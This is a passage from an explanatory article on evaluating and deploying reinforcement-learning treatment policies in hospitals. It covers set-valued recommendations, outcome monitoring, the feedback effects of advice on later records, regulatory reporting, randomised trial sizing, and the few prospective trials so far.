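The map is a good guide to where the policy and the doctors differ, and so to which cases a hospital should review first. It is less reliable for identifying poor treatment. The policy generally favoured higher PEEP or more oxygen, but not both together. Higher PEEP often improves oxygenation, which directly raises the interim reward, so part of the disagreement may reflect the choice of reward. The reward also combines several goals, so a given delta-Q can't be converted into a number of lives.

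The Dutch team proposes an alert when an individual patient's delta-Q changes suddenly. The alert could prompt a doctor to reassess a patient whose condition has changed, or to find a faulty measurement. The study was retrospective, so it is unknown whether such alerts would help clinicians or merely interrupt them.

### Offering more than one treatment

When the records cannot separate two treatments, a single recommendation gives a false impression of certainty. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues propose recommending a set of treatments instead. Their simpler method calculates a lower and an upper limit for the expected result of each treatment. It finds the highest lower limit, then keeps every treatment whose upper limit reaches it. Here is an invented example for one patient:

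| Treatment | Range for survival | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 78–86% | Yes |
| Medium dose | 75–84% | Yes |
| High dose | 60–72% | No |
| No drug | 55–80% | Yes |

The highest lower limit is 78%, so only the high dose drops out. The range for giving no drug is very wide, perhaps because few similar patients went untreated, so that option stays in the set. A clinician might wrongly conclude that giving no drug is as good as the low dose. The hospital should therefore show the range and the number of similar patients beside each option.

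A set of recommended treatments is also harder to evaluate than a single recommendation, because the result depends on which treatment the doctor chooses. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues calculate one value for a random choice and another for doctors who choose among the options in the same proportions as before. Suppose a set contains a treatment with 82% survival and one with 68%. Expected survival is 75% if doctors choose at random, and 80.6% if they keep choosing the better treatment nine times as often as the other.

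Their other method is a form of conformal prediction. It uses past cases to choose a cut-off for which treatments to include, so that the resulting set should usually contain a best treatment. Since nobody knows the best treatment for past patients, an algorithm has to guess it. The method replaces some guesses with random treatments to allow for mistakes, which makes the sets larger. The guarantee holds if there is enough randomness, but the amount required depends on unknown quantities.

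Both methods were tested on simulated patients with four possible treatments. For some patients, two treatments tied for best, and for the others a third was best. When a suitable linear model supplied the limits, the simpler method found exactly the right set for 81% of the patients with two best treatments and for all of the others. With a random forest, the figures were only 31% and 18%, because wide ranges left an average of 2.64 treatments in each set.

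In records of 18,538 fertility treatment cycles, most patients had several acceptable hormone doses, so a doctor could choose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. In a study of major blood transfusion after accidents, the selected method left the decision to the doctor for 15% of test patients. All the methods had estimated results close to the doctors' own, so the sets of acceptable treatments gave doctors more freedom without clear evidence of better survival.

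These methods cover one decision per patient. In sepsis, the value of a dose also depends on later treatment, so the range for that value would have to include uncertainty about every later step. The limits also assume that the records contain all the important reasons for doctors' choices.

### Comparing outcomes with predictions

After a system enters use, the hospital can add up its predicted deaths and compare the total with the deaths that occur. Small numbers make this comparison slow. If the death rate is p and there are n patients, the approximate 95% margin is:

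1.96 × √[ p (1 − p) / n ]

At 15% mortality, the formula gives these results:

| Patients | Margin (percentage points) | Time at 400 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 | 3 months |
| 400 | 3.5 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2½ years |

Among the first 100 patients, 8 to 22 deaths would be compatible with a predicted mortality of 15%. A hospital could detect a disastrous policy at that stage, but not one that raised mortality from 15% to 18%. It therefore also needs measures that can warn of harm sooner, such as the number of hours patients spend with very low blood pressure, although better blood pressure does not prove that survival has improved. The hospital should review serious events individually, without waiting for a statistical result.

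The hospital must also decide which prediction to compare outcomes with. The prediction for the learned policy applies only if doctors follow its advice throughout, and many will accept only part of it. Comparing only the patients whose doctors followed the advice would bring back the selection problems of matched stays. It is usually better to include all patients and compare their outcomes with the prediction for the clinicians' earlier policy. More deaths than predicted should trigger a pause and a review of cases. Fewer deaths are encouraging, but the patients may have been less ill, or other care may have improved.

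### How advice changes the later records

When clinicians follow a system's advice, new records no longer represent the care the system learned from. Suppose doctors gave a vasopressor to 80 of 200 similar patients a year before the system recommended it, and to 190 afterward. Only ten patients a year now go without the drug. With a death rate of 20%, the margin of error for those ten is about 25 percentage points, so the hospital can hardly tell whether the drug still helps. Those ten patients are probably also unusual, because their doctors had a reason to reject the advice.

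Retraining on these records can make an error permanent. In a model of doctors' choices, the recommended drug will look like normal practice. The policy's agreement with clinicians and its coverage check will both improve, even if patients do no better, because some of the recorded choices followed the policy's earlier advice.

A successful policy can also make a good prediction look wrong. If a model of outcomes under the old care predicts 15% mortality and the policy's advice lowers it to 12%, the model appears to predict too many deaths. Recalibrating it to 12% would be right for predicting outcomes under the new care, but the hospital would lose its estimate of mortality under the old care, which it needs for comparison.

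The software should store every recommendation, the model version, whether a clinician saw the advice, and the treatment the patient received. Recording what the clinician planned before seeing the advice also helps. The hospital should keep the original model unchanged as a reference and avoid retraining automatically on new cases.

The law requires some monitoring if the software counts as a medical device. Under United States federal rules, a hospital has ten working days to report to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review data throughout a device's use and to report serious incidents. It also requires a hospital that makes a device for its own patients to review its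 experience of using the device and correct any problems.

### Testing the advice in a randomised trial

A randomised trial avoids the main difficulty of comparing outcomes before and after a system enters use. The software runs for every patient, but investigators randomly assign which patients' doctors see its advice. The two groups should then be similar in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. Investigators compare everyone in each group, including patients whose doctors rejected the advice, so the result measures the effect of showing doctors the advice.

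To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from p₁ to p₂, each group needs roughly this many patients:

n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 2,030 patients in each group, or 4,060 in total, to detect a fall in mortality from 15% to 12%. One hospital with 400 patients a year would need about ten years to enroll them. The trial would have to be larger if doctors followed less of the advice. If they followed only half of the recommended changes and the benefit halved, mortality would fall only to 13.5%, and each group would need about 8,500 patients.

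Doctors may also remember the advice and use it for patients in the other group. Investigators can avoid this by randomising whole wards or hospitals, but patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, which increases the number needed by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients. If the recommendations for both groups are stored, investigators can later examine separately the patients for whom the advice differed from usual care.

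### The prospective trials so far

Very few learned policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning, published between 2016 and 2026, and found only three with a prospective human trial. Two others used simulation, and 45 relied entirely on past records. The three trials enrolled 36 patients between them, none in intensive care:

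| Treatment | Patients | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin for type 2 diabetes (2023) | 16 | 5 days | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease (2023) | 4 | Monthly clinic visits | Similar symptom control with less energy |
| Exercises for incontinence (2026) | 16 | 3 months | Median daily leaks fell from 7 to 4 |

The insulin trial had the most thorough preparation. Before the bedside review, Wang and colleagues compared RL-DITR with 15 physicians on 40 past patients, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The system's average error was 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior. In another group of patients, a panel preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating physician's in about 65% of direct comparisons. Both tests measured agreement with experts rather than patient outcomes.

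In the trial, physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The share of time that patients' glucose spent in the target range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last. Time below the range hardly changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. This is good early evidence that doctors can use the system without obvious harm. But the trial had no control group, and the patients had entered hospital to improve their glucose control, so ordinary care would probably have lowered their glucose too.

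The incontinence trial has the same weakness. Fan and colleagues note that symptoms typically last 3 to 12 months after surgery, so some of the men would have improved over the three months even without the app. The policy's reward also depended mainly on whether patients completed their exercises and used the app, although changes in leakage could raise or lower its penalties. Fan and colleagues therefore present the results as exploratory.

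*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compares off-policy estimates with the results of using the learned policies, which sepsis researchers have been unable to do. The patients had implanted devices that stimulate the brain to control tremor and slow movement. Approved devices stimulate at a fixed strength, whereas the learned policies adjusted the strength in response to brain signals. Between monthly visits, the team trained new policies on all the data collected so far, estimated how each would perform and chose the most promising for the next visit.

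The team reports that its method estimated the policies' returns accurately and ranked the policies correctly. The method learned a model of how patients respond, including the movement tests and patient ratings that were recorded only once, at the end of a session. The study had only four patients, so it provides little evidence of how the method would work in others, but it shows that researchers can test a policy's predicted value directly when the treatment allows it.

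This was possible because a brain stimulation session gives a result the same day, the same patient can try several policies, and doctors can safely vary the strength within a set range. Gao and colleagues could also collect data with randomly chosen strengths, which gave them coverage that hospital records often lack. In contrast, a patient with septic shock has one stay and one survival outcome, and no doctor would choose a vasopressor dose at random just to collect data.
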